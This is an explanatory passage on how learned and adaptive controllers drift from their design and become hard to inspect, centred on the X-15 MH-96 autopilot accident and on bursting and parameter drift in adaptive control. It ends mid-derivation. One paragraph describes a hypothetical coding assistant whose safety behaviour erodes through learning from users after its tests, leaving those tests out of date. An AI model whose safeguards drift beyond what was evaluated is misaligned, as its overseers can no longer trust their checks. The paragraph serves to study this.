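# How learned control systems drift from their design and become hard to inspect, and what is done about it

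## What it means for a learned controller to depart from its design

A controller is a device or program that steers something towards a goal. A thermostat steers the temperature of a house, an autopilot steers an aircraft, and a software agent steers a computer through a task. Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, even when it is software. For most of the history of engineering, people wrote the rules that controllers follow. In a learned controller, training or experience sets at least part of the behaviour. Learned controllers date from the self-adjusting autopilots of the 1950s and now include neural networks that drive cars and AI agents that write software.

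A controller normally comes with a specification, a written statement of what it should do and how to build it. Learned controllers can depart from their specifications in ways that hand-written ones mostly cannot, and these departures can be hard to detect by inspecting the system's internals.

### The feedback loop

In cruise control, the driver sets a desired speed and the speedometer measures the actual one. The difference between them is the error. The controller presses the accelerator in proportion to the error, and the constant of proportion is called the gain. With a high gain, a small shortfall in speed produces a hard push on the pedal. The car speeds up, the speedometer measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats.

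Rowell (2008), in *Dynamics and Control II*, a set of MIT lecture notes, works out what the gain does. Let B stand for the drag on the car per unit of speed, and G for the gain multiplied by the force the engine delivers per unit of pedal. On a level road the car settles at

settled speed = desired speed × G / (B + G)

which is always a little too slow, because the controller needs some error to keep the pedal down at all. If G is nine times B, a driver who asks for 100 km/h gets 90. If G is 99 times B, the driver gets 99. A hill takes off a further amount, the downhill pull divided by (B + G), so the higher gain also cuts the effect of the hill to a tenth. The car responds faster too.

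In a real car, too much gain makes the speed swing, even though these equations imply that more gain is always better. The engine takes a moment to respond and the speed reading lags, so a controller with a very high gain keeps accelerating the car after it has reached its target speed, then overcorrects. Unmodelled dynamics are real behaviours of the plant, such as delays and vibrations, that the designer's equations leave out.

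The gain is a parameter, an adjustable number inside the controller. An engineer who fixes the gain picks one value for a car of roughly known weight. If the car later tows a trailer, that value may no longer be suitable, but it will still match the specification.

The alternative is to let the system adjust the gain while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, quote a definition from 1957: an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. Control engineers call this adaptation, and machine-learning researchers call it online learning. Aircraft supplied the motive. Fast jets meet such a wide range of conditions that constant gains could confine them to a small part of it, and the X-15 rocket plane, which broke up in flight in 1967, carried a self-adjusting autopilot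 for this reason. The machinery can be very simple. In a rule from 1958 that Annaswamy and Fradkov reproduce, the error is the gap between the plant's output and a reference output, and the gain changes like this:

rate of change of gain = −k × error × (change in error per unit of gain)

The constant k sets the speed of learning. If the error is positive and a little more gain would shrink it, the last factor is negative, so the minus signs cancel and the gain goes up.

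The textbook *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes an adaptive control system as a hierarchy. An ordinary feedback loop holds the speed, and an adaptation loop above it maintains the quality of the control by retuning the feedback loop. Designers often add a monitoring level on top, which decides whether conditions are right for adaptation to work. The arrangement assumes that for every state the plant may get into, some setting of the same fixed structure will work, so learning only has to find that setting.

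In simulations from Landau and colleagues' book, the plant changed part-way through each run, so that its natural frequency of oscillation fell from 1 to 0.6 radians per second. A conventional controller with fixed parameters then performed badly. When the same controller was allowed to adapt, it recovered its old performance after a transition, except for a persistent small, fast oscillation. The oscillation came from unmodelled dynamics, because the adaptation loop was fitting a simpler model than the true plant. Extra filtering removed it but slowed learning. A third controller, with fixed parameters chosen to suit a whole family of plants, was a little sluggish from the start but coped with the change without learning. Landau and colleagues advise designing this kind of controller first and adding adaptation afterwards.

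A neural network trained beforehand consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) are its parameters. It can have a great many parameters. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described a network with about 250,000 parameters that the chipmaker NVIDIA built to steer a car from camera images. The team recorded about 72 hours of human driving, gave the network single frames, compared its steering commands with the driver's, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. They also shifted and rotated some images to mimic a car that was off-centre, and paired these with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds, because a network trained only on good driving would slowly wander off the road. The result was a policy, a learned mapping from what a system observes to what it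 does. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered for about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns.

The weights of NVIDIA's network did not change on the road. A learned system whose parameters stay fixed during use is called "frozen", or "locked" by medical regulators. The network therefore had a constant rule, like the cruise control with the fixed gain, but no engineer had written the network's rule.

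### Three kinds of departure

Unspecified structure is internal organisation that training produces and the specification does not describe. It is present as soon as training ends. NVIDIA's network, for example, contained detectors for the outline of the road, although its only training signal was the steering angle. Bojarski and colleagues could see the outlines when they plotted the activity of the first two layers. They had meant the early layers to extract features from the image and the later ones to act as the controller, but after training the whole network together they could not cleanly separate the two functions. In a follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues looked for the parts of the image that most influenced the steering. These included lane markings and other cars, as expected, but also bushes along the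 edge of the road, which the team listed among the features that engineers would find hard to anticipate.

The 2016 team deliberately gave up some readability in exchange for performance. They argued that engineers choose intermediate steps such as lane detection because people find them easy to interpret, and that this does not guarantee the best driving.

Drift is a change in a system's parameters, memory or tools, during use, away from what its makers designed or tested. For example, the gain of a self-tuning cruise control might creep upwards over months of noisy speed readings until it reaches a value that nobody ever tried on a road. A change that stays within the design is not drift. Many airliner autopilots constantly change their gains by looking them up in a table according to speed and altitude, which engineers call gain scheduling. These autopilots stay within their design because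 an engineer approved every entry in the table. An adaptive gain is also supposed to change, but it drifts when it leaves the region its designers had in mind.

Environment shift is a change in the plant or its surroundings that makes an unchanged controller less suitable. A clear example comes from breast screening, though the AI system involved reads images and doesn't control anything. After a software update to a mammography scanner, the system had three times as many women called back for further checks, although the AI itself had not changed. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the case in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review for the UK medicines regulator.

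Much of the confusion about how learned controllers depart from their design comes from the word "drift", which has several meanings. In some writing on medical AI, it covers changes in the patients, in the measuring equipment and in the way doctors label a disease, and even a manufacturer's deliberate change to a decision threshold. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, similarly defines "data drift" as a change in the inputs that a model receives. Control engineers, however, use "parameter drift" to mean a change inside the controller.

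The difference can be tested, at least roughly. By the FDA's definition a locked model gives the same output each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. So record a batch of inputs on the day of approval and run the same batch through the system a year later. If the outputs differ, the system has changed. If they match and results in the field have still got worse, the likelier cause is the world outside. (A match clears the system only for the inputs in the batch. And a chatbot that picks its words partly at random would fail the letter of the FDA's definition with every weight frozen, so there the comparison has to be statistical.)

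Distinguishing environment shift, parameter drift, and unspecified structure matters because a remedy for one can worsen another. Adaptive control handles environment shift by adjusting the controller as the plant changes, but this also allows its parameters to drift. Freezing the parameters stops the drift but leaves the controller unable to adapt to later changes in its surroundings. Unspecified structure can make those changes more harmful. For example, a network that steers partly by roadside bushes may do worse on a road without them, and nobody who had read only the specification would think to check.

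### Opacity

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out from a system's internals what it will do and why. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of it, and most later writers start from her list. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the workings to itself. The second is lack of skill, since most people cannot read code or control equations. The third is a mismatch between how the system computes and how people reason. Machine learning optimises over a very large number of quantities at once, and the result need not break down into steps that mean anything to a person. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on medical AI, calls this third source "cognitive mismatch" and treats it as distinctive of several of the most powerful kinds of model.

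Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. If a carmaker hides its cruise-control gain, a court or regulator can order it to publish the number. If the driver cannot interpret the number, an engineer can explain it. Neither remedy helps much with NVIDIA's network. Its builders had all 250,000 parameters and the relevant skills, yet they ended their 2016 paper by calling for better ways to visualise the network's internal processing.

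Later papers have revised these categories. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing. These are close to Burrell's secrecy and mismatch. The paper adds "deep" opacity, which concerns what information the data hold and how that information stands up to new methods or additional data. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends the list to six forms for AI governance, including some for which disclosure is not enough. The most useful refinement for learned controllers is in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). Some systems are so large that even experts cannot understand them, though each part is intelligible. With machine learning, people may also not know which elements of the finished program came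 from human decisions, which follow logically from those decisions, and which came from the training data. A person who cannot tell which parts were designed will struggle to tell what has departed from the design.

Opacity and drift can each occur without the other. NVIDIA's network was opaque but did not drift, because its weights did not change during a drive. The same was true of a circuit that a computer program evolved in the 1990s, which engineers could not fully explain. The self-tuning cruise control is easy to inspect but can drift. It has one gain, which anybody with access can read off a screen, and the formula for the settled speed shows how that gain affects the car at that moment. The gain can still move far from its tested value while nobody is looking at the screen.

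Even with one parameter, reading its current value is easier than predicting how it will change. Landau and colleagues note that an adaptive system is nonlinear, because the controller's parameters depend on measurements that the controller itself has influenced. The simple arithmetic used for a fixed loop no longer describes the whole system. Drifting systems therefore vary in how easy they are to read, and one with a single parameter is among the easier ones.

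### Noticing a departure, and deciding what to do about it

Two questions keep returning in the later history. The first is whether anyone can tell that a system has departed from its design.

Good performance is weak evidence that a learned controller still follows its design. Landau and colleagues describe an adaptive controller as a feedback system whose controlled variable is performance. Such a controller adjusts its parameters to keep measured performance steady, so an observer who monitors only that measurement may not notice the parameters changing.

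The results of tests before release can also go out of date if a system keeps learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrates this with a thought experiment about a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps updating its weights from users' reactions. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, many of them for honest reasons. Over thousands of conversations it comes to refuse less, without anyone attacking it, and the test results no longer describe the model in use. Continuous testing does not easily solve this, because the system also learns from the tests. When the piece appeared in January 2026, the big AI companies' models did not learn from users in this way; the companies trained a model, froze it, tested it and released it.

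Operators also have to decide what to do with a system that still works but that nobody fully understands any more. They can limit how much it may learn, freeze it, or require approval for each update. They can pair it with a simpler, well-tested fallback controller that takes over when the learned controller leaves its safe limits. They can also go back to an earlier version or switch the system off. Each of these measures has drawbacks, which are hardest to justify while the system is working well.

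How hard it is to undo a change depends on where it is stored. According to the Oxford piece, if an assistant has picked up something harmful from a document it looks up, someone can delete the document. If the harmful pattern is in the weights, nobody knows how to remove it reliably. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights would remove it, but would also erase everything useful the system had learned since.

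## Self-adjusting autopilots and the loss of the X-15 in 1967

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often know very little about what went on inside it, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. He described this as a feature of such machines, not a danger.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of feedback in animals and machines), argued in *Science* in May 1960 that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both effective and dangerous. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its programmer at draughts. He worried most about speed. People can in principle criticise and correct a machine, but if it acts much faster than they do, the correction may come too late.

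Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, it produces only what people put into it. He allowed that a neural network might be an exception. Nobody would know its internal connections, so its precise behaviour would be unpredictable and might be dangerous. But the largest networks anyone could then build were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and Samuel did not think them much of a threat.

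By then the US Air Force had already ordered a self-adjusting autopilot for a rocket plane.

### The MIT rule

The 1958 formula that Annaswamy and Fradkov reproduce became known as the MIT rule, after the university where engineers devised it. It is an early use of gradient descent, the method that still trains neural networks. Write e for the error, θ for the gain and γ for the learning speed. The reference output comes from a reference model, which behaves as the designer wants the plant to behave. The aim is to make the squared error small:

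J = ½ e²

Gradient descent changes θ in whichever direction reduces J, and changes it faster where the slope is steeper:

dθ/dt = −γ × dJ/dθ = −γ × e × de/dθ

The factor de/dθ is hard to calculate because it depends on the plant, which the designer doesn't fully know. In practice, engineers use an estimate from the reference model instead. The derivation also assumes that θ stays nearly constant while the plant responds to it, which is reasonable only if learning is slow.

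A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the plant's output y follows

y″ + y′ + y = θ r

where r is a steady command and the primes stand for rates of change. The reference model is the same equation with θ fixed at 1, so it settles at r. The MIT rule then becomes dθ/dt = −γ r (y − r), and combining the two equations gives

y‴ + y″ + y′ + γ r² (y − r) = 0

Disturbances die away only if γ r² is less than 1, according to the standard stability test for equations of this kind. If γ is 0.5, a command of 1 is safe, but a command of 2 makes γ r² equal to 2, and the output swings ever more widely around its target. The plant and the learning rule are the same in both cases, and an engineer who tested only small commands would have missed the instability.

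The cause is delay, as it is in a cruise control with too much gain. The plant takes time to respond, so a fast learner keeps changing θ in response to errors that an older value of θ produced. Around 1960, engineers had to find a safe γ largely by analysis of special cases, simulation, and trial and error. Theorists later found learning rules that they could prove stable.

### How the MH-96 worked

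A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and dropped it. The X-15's rocket could then take it above 350,000 feet, where the air is so thin that the tail surfaces have little effect and small jets have to turn the aircraft. As the X-15 fell back into thicker air, the tail rapidly became effective again, so a gain high enough for thin air would then be far too high.

Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot selected. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a self-adjusting system from the company Minneapolis-Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) and Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a 1970 paper from the same NASA centre, describe how it worked:

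1. When the pilot moved the stick, the system calculated how fast an ideal aircraft would rotate in response. The ideal aircraft covered about 63% of the change in half a second in pitch (nose up or down), and in a third of a second in roll.
2. Gyroscopes measured the actual rotation. The system multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly.
3. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the control loop would start to shake if the gain was too high. This frequency lay above the aircraft's own natural frequency and below the lowest frequency at which its structure vibrated.
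4. A circuit compared the size of these oscillations with a fixed threshold. If they were smaller, the gain went up. If they were larger, it went down.

In theory, the gain therefore stayed at what engineers called the critical gain, the edge of instability, and control was always as tight as it could safely be. The MH-96 needed no table of gains and no readings of airspeed or altitude. It had only one adaptive gain each for pitch, roll and yaw (nose left or right), so opacity was never the main difficulty.

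Step 3 was the weak point because things other than the gain affected the oscillations that the filter measured. Turbulence, electrical noise and abrupt stick movements contain some oscillation at the chosen frequency, so they pushed the gain down even when it was not too high. This seldom mattered, since the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. The opposite error was more serious. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation, and the gain would then rise past its critical value. The control loop would oscillate more and more strongly until the actuators that moved the surfaces reached their maximum speed, after which the oscillation sustained itself in what engineers call a limit cycle.

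Slack in the mechanical linkages had a similar effect. The X-15 had much more slack than the F-101 fighter, on which engineers had tested a system built on the same concepts. The slack absorbed small movements, so no oscillation appeared, and the gain drifted above the critical value until a larger movement set off a brief burst of shaking. The engineers found this problem on a ground simulator and largely fixed it before flight.

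The MH-96 flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, and NASA found that most of the time it did not operate near the critical gain. Pilots usually couldn't tell. They also didn't notice eight failures of electronic components, which only maintenance technicians found. Each channel had a duplicate, and if one was lost, the other raised its gain to compensate. This was good engineering, but it meant that a pilot could not judge the system's condition from how well the aircraft flew.

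There were warnings on two flights, when the pilot briefly lost control in roll. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and the pitch axis had taken all the available movement. One incident began with a fairly modest pitch command while the gain was at its maximum, far above critical. Neil Armstrong had a different problem in 1962, on the MH-96's fourth test flight. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reports that he tried to push the nose down while an automatic hold mode opposed the command, and the aircraft skipped back out of the atmosphere. The hold mode was an autopilot function separate from the self-adjusting gain.

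### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to high altitude with a full schedule of experiments. The clock times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet. |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod starts arcing. Electrical noise spreads through the aircraft and lasts until 10:33:53. |
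| 10:31:28 | Adams reports malfunction lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins rocking the wings for an experiment and banks further than planned. The nose starts to drift slowly to the right. |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, the part of the system that suppresses unwanted rotation. |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control tells Adams that the aircraft is passing its peak, at about 261,000 feet. |
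| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to the left-hand stick, which works the jets directly. |
| 10:33:39 | Adams says that the aircraft feels "squirrelly". |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

For the first few minutes the gains were often too low. Thompson and Welsh show from the flight data that the noise repeatedly drove them down and slowed their return. This would have made little difference in the lower atmosphere, but it mattered on this flight because the gain also controlled the automatic jets. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the designers had the system switch the jets on when the average gain reached 90% and off again at 60%. The noise therefore disabled the jets for most of the time that the aircraft was above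 the useful atmosphere.

Adams had no indication of this in the cockpit. Thompson and Welsh add that, unluckily, the jets had just come back on each time he was due to perform a particular manoeuvre, and the aircraft responded.

Adams seems to have realised shortly after the peak that something was wrong, and he switched to the left-hand stick. He then apparently misread the attitude display and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. The automatic jets would have resisted this turn if they had been working. The aircraft was flying sideways when it entered the spin, at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5 according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014).

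During the spin, the gains became too high rather than too low. Fast rotation and large stick commands masked the oscillations that would have lowered them, and all three rose to their maximum. About ten seconds into the spin, the high yaw rate falsely triggered a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope, and the circuit cut off the yaw damping, again with no indication to the pilot.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. The pitch gain should have dropped as the aircraft fell into thickening air, but it stayed high. The tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, or roughly one and a half seconds per cycle, and Adams had no effective control in pitch or roll. The pitching grew until the forces broke the airframe at 60,000 to 65,000 feet, killing Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a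 NASA review (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), calls this the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member in a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### Two explanations of the accident

In their 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky attribute the loss mainly to a failure of the control design. They simulated a typical high-altitude mission using a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96. Eighty seconds in, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, stayed about 15 degrees off course near its peak altitude, then left its planned path and went into a spin. The adaptive gain also went into a limit cycle.

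Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and repeated the failure. The new controller started from a conventional one designed for ten points along the flight path and learned only a correction to it. Its learning rule accounted for the limits on how far the control surfaces could move, and a bound stopped the learned parameters from growing indefinitely. The new controller completed the mission almost as well as it had without the failure. They concluded that with such a controller every one of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

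That conclusion is much too strong. The 80% loss is their assumption, and they say only that the disturbance "could have" caused a change of this kind, whereas Thompson and Welsh's flight data show noise lowering the gains and disabling the jets. The model's only controls are the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder, so it cannot simulate the loss of the jets. It also replaces the pilot with a simple automatic loop, so it cannot simulate a pilot misreading a display. The simulation does show that the MH-96 could not cope with one severe fault that a later design could handle. The later design had an advantage, since its builders had designed it for this kind of fault.

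Dydek and colleagues also report that their model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. They attribute the missing recovery to piloting techniques that their controller lacked. The difference matters because the limit cycle that destroyed the real aircraft began seven seconds after Adams was out of the spin. The simulated limit cycle occurred during a fall from which the aircraft had not recovered, when, as they acknowledge, the model was probably no longer accurate. They worked from the radio transcript because they believed that no recorded flight data was available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a plot of the flight, including the pitch gain, in 1970. The journal version of Dydek and colleagues' paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful and examines how the controller and aircraft "might have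 led" to the crash.

Barshi and colleagues assign responsibility far more widely. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment that arced, because they did not class it as critical to flight. The attitude display had two modes, one of which pilots used only occasionally, and Adams's inputs in the last minute before the spin were consistent with his mistaking one mode for the other. The MH-96 had a known tendency to enter limit cycles at or near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he moved to the left-hand stick, but apparently forgot.

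Ground control had evidence of trouble from 10:31:07, when the data from the aircraft became erratic and stopped matching radar. During the wing-rocking, one member of the team told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem. The flight controller kept reassuring Adams and told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before the first report of a spin.

This account is more reliable on the order of events and what people on the ground could have known than on what would have saved the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight was "very likely" recoverable if ground control had aborted it, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Both judgments are reasonable but can't be tested. Disengaging the system was also risky. NASA's 1971 report rated the chance of a successful re-entry from high altitude without any automatic damping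 as low. Adams would have needed to switch the system off to fly manually, then restore suitable damping before he reached thicker air.

What Adams perceived is also uncertain. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board thought vertigo had contributed to the crash. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation and found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. Their finding does not rule out disorientation during the minute in which he turned the aircraft the wrong way.

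The two explanations are compatible on the final seconds. Barshi and colleagues agree that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, whatever had brought it to that point. According to NASA (2015), engineers had considered this oscillation benign within its own subsystem, but it became deadly in combination with other failures.

Thompson and Welsh had reached a similar conclusion in 1970. They considered the adaptive concept only partly to blame, since separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster actuators, would also have prevented this failure. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. The system had functioned as designed, and its design had not allowed for this combination of conditions.

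On that evidence, Samuel was right about the MH-96, since its rule for changing the gain did only what engineers had built it to do. But the gain still drifted to a value that was unsafe for the conditions. Wiener's worry about speed also fits the accident, because there were only 17 seconds between the start of the limit cycle and the break-up to notice that the gain was too high and turn it down by hand.

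The X-15 may not have needed a self-adjusting autopilot. In an appendix to NASA's report, one pilot called the MH-96 "vastly superior" above the atmosphere and during re-entry because it left time to check other instruments. For the rest of the flight, pilots rated the fixed-gain X-15s about as highly. Thompson and Welsh advised designers to choose an adaptive system only if it had distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one. NASA still borrowed concepts from the X-15's system for an adaptive control system for its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

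## Why parameters drift while performance looks good, 1970s to 1990s

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had replaced the MIT rule with learning rules that they could prove stable. A small example shows how such proofs work. Let x be an error that the controller should hold at zero, and suppose that the plant simply adds up whatever the controller sends it, so that x′ = u. The controller sends u = −kx and adjusts its gain by the rule

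k′ = x²

so the gain rises for as long as there is any error. Now pick any positive number k* and define

V = x² + (k − k*)²

which combines the size of the error with the distance of the gain from k*. Its rate of change works out as V′ = −2k*x². V can therefore never grow, so neither x nor k can run off to infinity, and V keeps falling until x reaches zero.

The proof constrains the error much more tightly than the gain. Once x is zero, V stops falling, and k stays at whatever value it has reached. According to *Accelerating Adaptive Systems via Normalized Parameter Estimation Laws* (2025), adaptive control usually requires the plant to reach the desired state, while finding the true parameters is desirable but secondary. That is sensible in a plant with no disturbances or unmodelled dynamics, but real plants have both.

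### Bursting

In the 1970s, engineers began to report that a plant under adaptive control could run well for a long time, perhaps a week, then suddenly oscillate and settle again without anyone intervening. They called this bursting. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace accounts of it to papers from 1977, 1981 and 1985. The last of these is Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Anderson argued that practitioners had been right to distrust adaptive control and reviewed the methods that had failed.

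Anderson's example is a plant with two unknown numbers, b and c:

y′ + cy = bu

In an oven, for example, y could be the temperature above that of the room, u the heater power, b the heating effect of each unit of power, and c the rate at which heat leaks out. The controller estimates b and c from its measurements of y and u, then calculates the feedback that would suit an oven with those values.

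If the oven stays at a constant temperature, y′ is zero and the equation reduces to cy = bu, so the measurements determine only the ratio b/c. If the true values are b = c = 1, estimates of b = c = 0.1 fit the data just as well. So do estimates of b = c = −0.1, which describe an oven that cools when the heater comes on.

These estimates lead to very different controllers. Suppose that the design calls for a pole at −3, meaning that deviations from the set point should die away as e^(−3t). Write r for the set point and q for the shared value of the two estimates. The controller that would do this for the estimated oven is

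u = [3r − (3 − q)y] / q

and applying it to the real oven gives

y′ = −(3/q)(y − r)

The actual pole is therefore at −3/q. With estimates of (1, 1) it is at −3, as intended. With (0.1, 0.1) it moves to −30, because the feedback gain rises from 2 to 29. With (−0.1, −0.1) it is at +30, so any deviation grows nearly threefold every thirtieth of a second. But for every positive q the temperature settles at exactly r, so an operator watching the thermometer would have no reason to suspect that the estimates were wrong.

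Measurement noise moves q up and down, and nothing in the data pushes it back towards 1. Eventually q gets so small that the high gain excites lags the model leaves out, or an update carries q past zero. Either way, the temperature begins to swing. The swings make y′ nonzero, so only the true b and c now fit the data. The estimates return to about 1, the temperature settles, and the drift begins again.

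The oven lacked what control engineers call persistent excitation: inputs varied enough, and varied for long enough, to identify every parameter. Formally, let φ be the list of signals that the unknown parameters multiply (here y and u). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, from any starting time,

sum of φφᵀ over the window ≥ αI

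where I is the identity matrix. In words, φ has to point in as many independent directions as there are parameters during every window. At a constant set point, φ always points the same way, so the data can identify only one parameter. A single sine wave is enough for two. Anderson's remedy in 1985 was to feed in signals with a rich mix of frequencies, which would mean deliberately varying the temperature of an oven that somebody wants to keep steady.

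Noise is not essential to bursting. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with one unknown parameter and no randomness at all:

y(t + 1) = θ y(t) + a + u(t)

The designer's model omits the constant a. The controller estimates θ, cancels its effect, and aims for the set point y₀. The output can settle at exactly y₀ only if the estimate of θ is too high by a/y₀, which compensates for the missing constant. Any deviation from y₀ is then multiplied by −a/y₀ at each step. Deviations shrink if a is smaller than y₀ and learning is slow, but if a is larger, the swings grow and the output bursts. During the burst, y is so large that a has little effect by comparison, and the controller estimates θ accurately, which restores stability for a while.

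Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that a small disturbance can cause a large burst. In a simple numerical version of his argument, an estimator assumes that y = wθ, where w is a signal it can measure. The true θ is 1, and a disturbance of magnitude at most 0.03 is added to y. While w stays between −0.01 and 0.01, a disturbance equal to 3w is within the limit and makes y equal to 4w. The data are then identical to disturbance-free data from a plant with θ = 4, so any estimator that converges to the right answer on disturbance-free data must converge to 4. When w later rises to 1, the prediction is wrong by 3, a hundred times the largest possible disturbance.

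A smaller disturbance doesn't help, because the parameters could still drift during a quieter period while performance looked good. The size of the burst depends on how large w can become and how wide a range of θ the designer allows. Two decades after the first reports, Tsakalis still counted bursting among the major obstacles to practical, reliable adaptive algorithms.

### Drift under a constant disturbance

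A parameter can also drift steadily in one direction. Take the plant from the start of this section and add a constant disturbance of 1:

x′ = −kx + 1
k′ = x²

The stability proof no longer holds, because V′ is now −2k*x² + 2x, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and 1/k*. V can therefore grow when the error is small.

An approximation shows what happens next. The error x settles in a time of about 1/k, while k changes much more slowly. So treat k as constant while x settles, which gives x ≈ 1/k. Substituting this into the learning rule gives k′ ≈ 1/k², and therefore

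k³ ≈ 3t, or k ≈ (3t)^(1/3)

The approximation is poor for the first few seconds if k starts near 1, but it soon becomes very good. The next correction to x is 1/k⁵, which is one part in 10,000 when k is 10.

The error keeps shrinking, from about 0.2 after 42 seconds to 0.1 after five and a half minutes and 0.05 after 44 minutes. In these equations, the gain can rise forever without doing harm.

Now suppose that the actuator has two lags of 0.1 seconds each, which the designer left out. With the gain held fixed, the loop obeys

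0.01x‴ + 0.2x″ + x′ + kx = 1

The standard test for equations of this kind shows that the system is stable only if 0.01k is less than 0.2, which means k must be less than 20. The gain reaches 20 after 20³/3 seconds, or about 2,700 seconds, when the error is the smallest it has ever been. An oscillation then starts at 10 radians per second. The learning rule responds by raising the gain further, because x² is never negative, so this system, unlike Anderson's oven, cannot recover.

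Engineers would call this wind-up. The learning rule is an integrator, a device that adds up its input over time, so a small but persistent input eventually adds up to a large total. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain parameter drift the same way. For a disturbance of size d, the time to instability is 8000/(3d²) seconds, so weaker disturbances take longer. A disturbance of 0.1 takes about three days, so a test lasting an afternoon would not reveal the problem.

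Neural networks that learn during use can drift in the same way. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), if a network cannot represent the plant exactly, its weights may drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays within bounds.

### The Rohrs counterexample

From 1980, Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, presented simulations at control conferences in which the new, provably stable algorithms became unstable. The journal version is by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their plant, in the notation where s stands for a rate of change, was

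y = [2 / (s + 1)] × [229 / (s² + 30s + 229)] × u

The designer knows about the first bracket, a lag of one second. The second bracket is the unmodelled part, a fast and heavily damped response that most engineers would ignore. The plant was supposed to match a reference model, 3/(s + 3). The controller had two adjustable gains, one on the command and one on the measured output. The loop was stable at their starting values, and by the standard test it stays stable until the size of the feedback gain, initially 0.65, passes about 17.

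| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle, but the feedback gain drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3 | The same, in under 20 minutes of simulated time |

Two mechanisms produced these results. At 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles per second), the plant lags its command so much that it moves in the opposite direction. Corrections at that frequency reinforce the error, and learning makes those corrections stronger.

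The other mechanism works at any frequency. The learning rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If the error contains A sin(ωt + ψ) and the measured signal contains B sin ωt, the product has an average value of

½AB cos ψ

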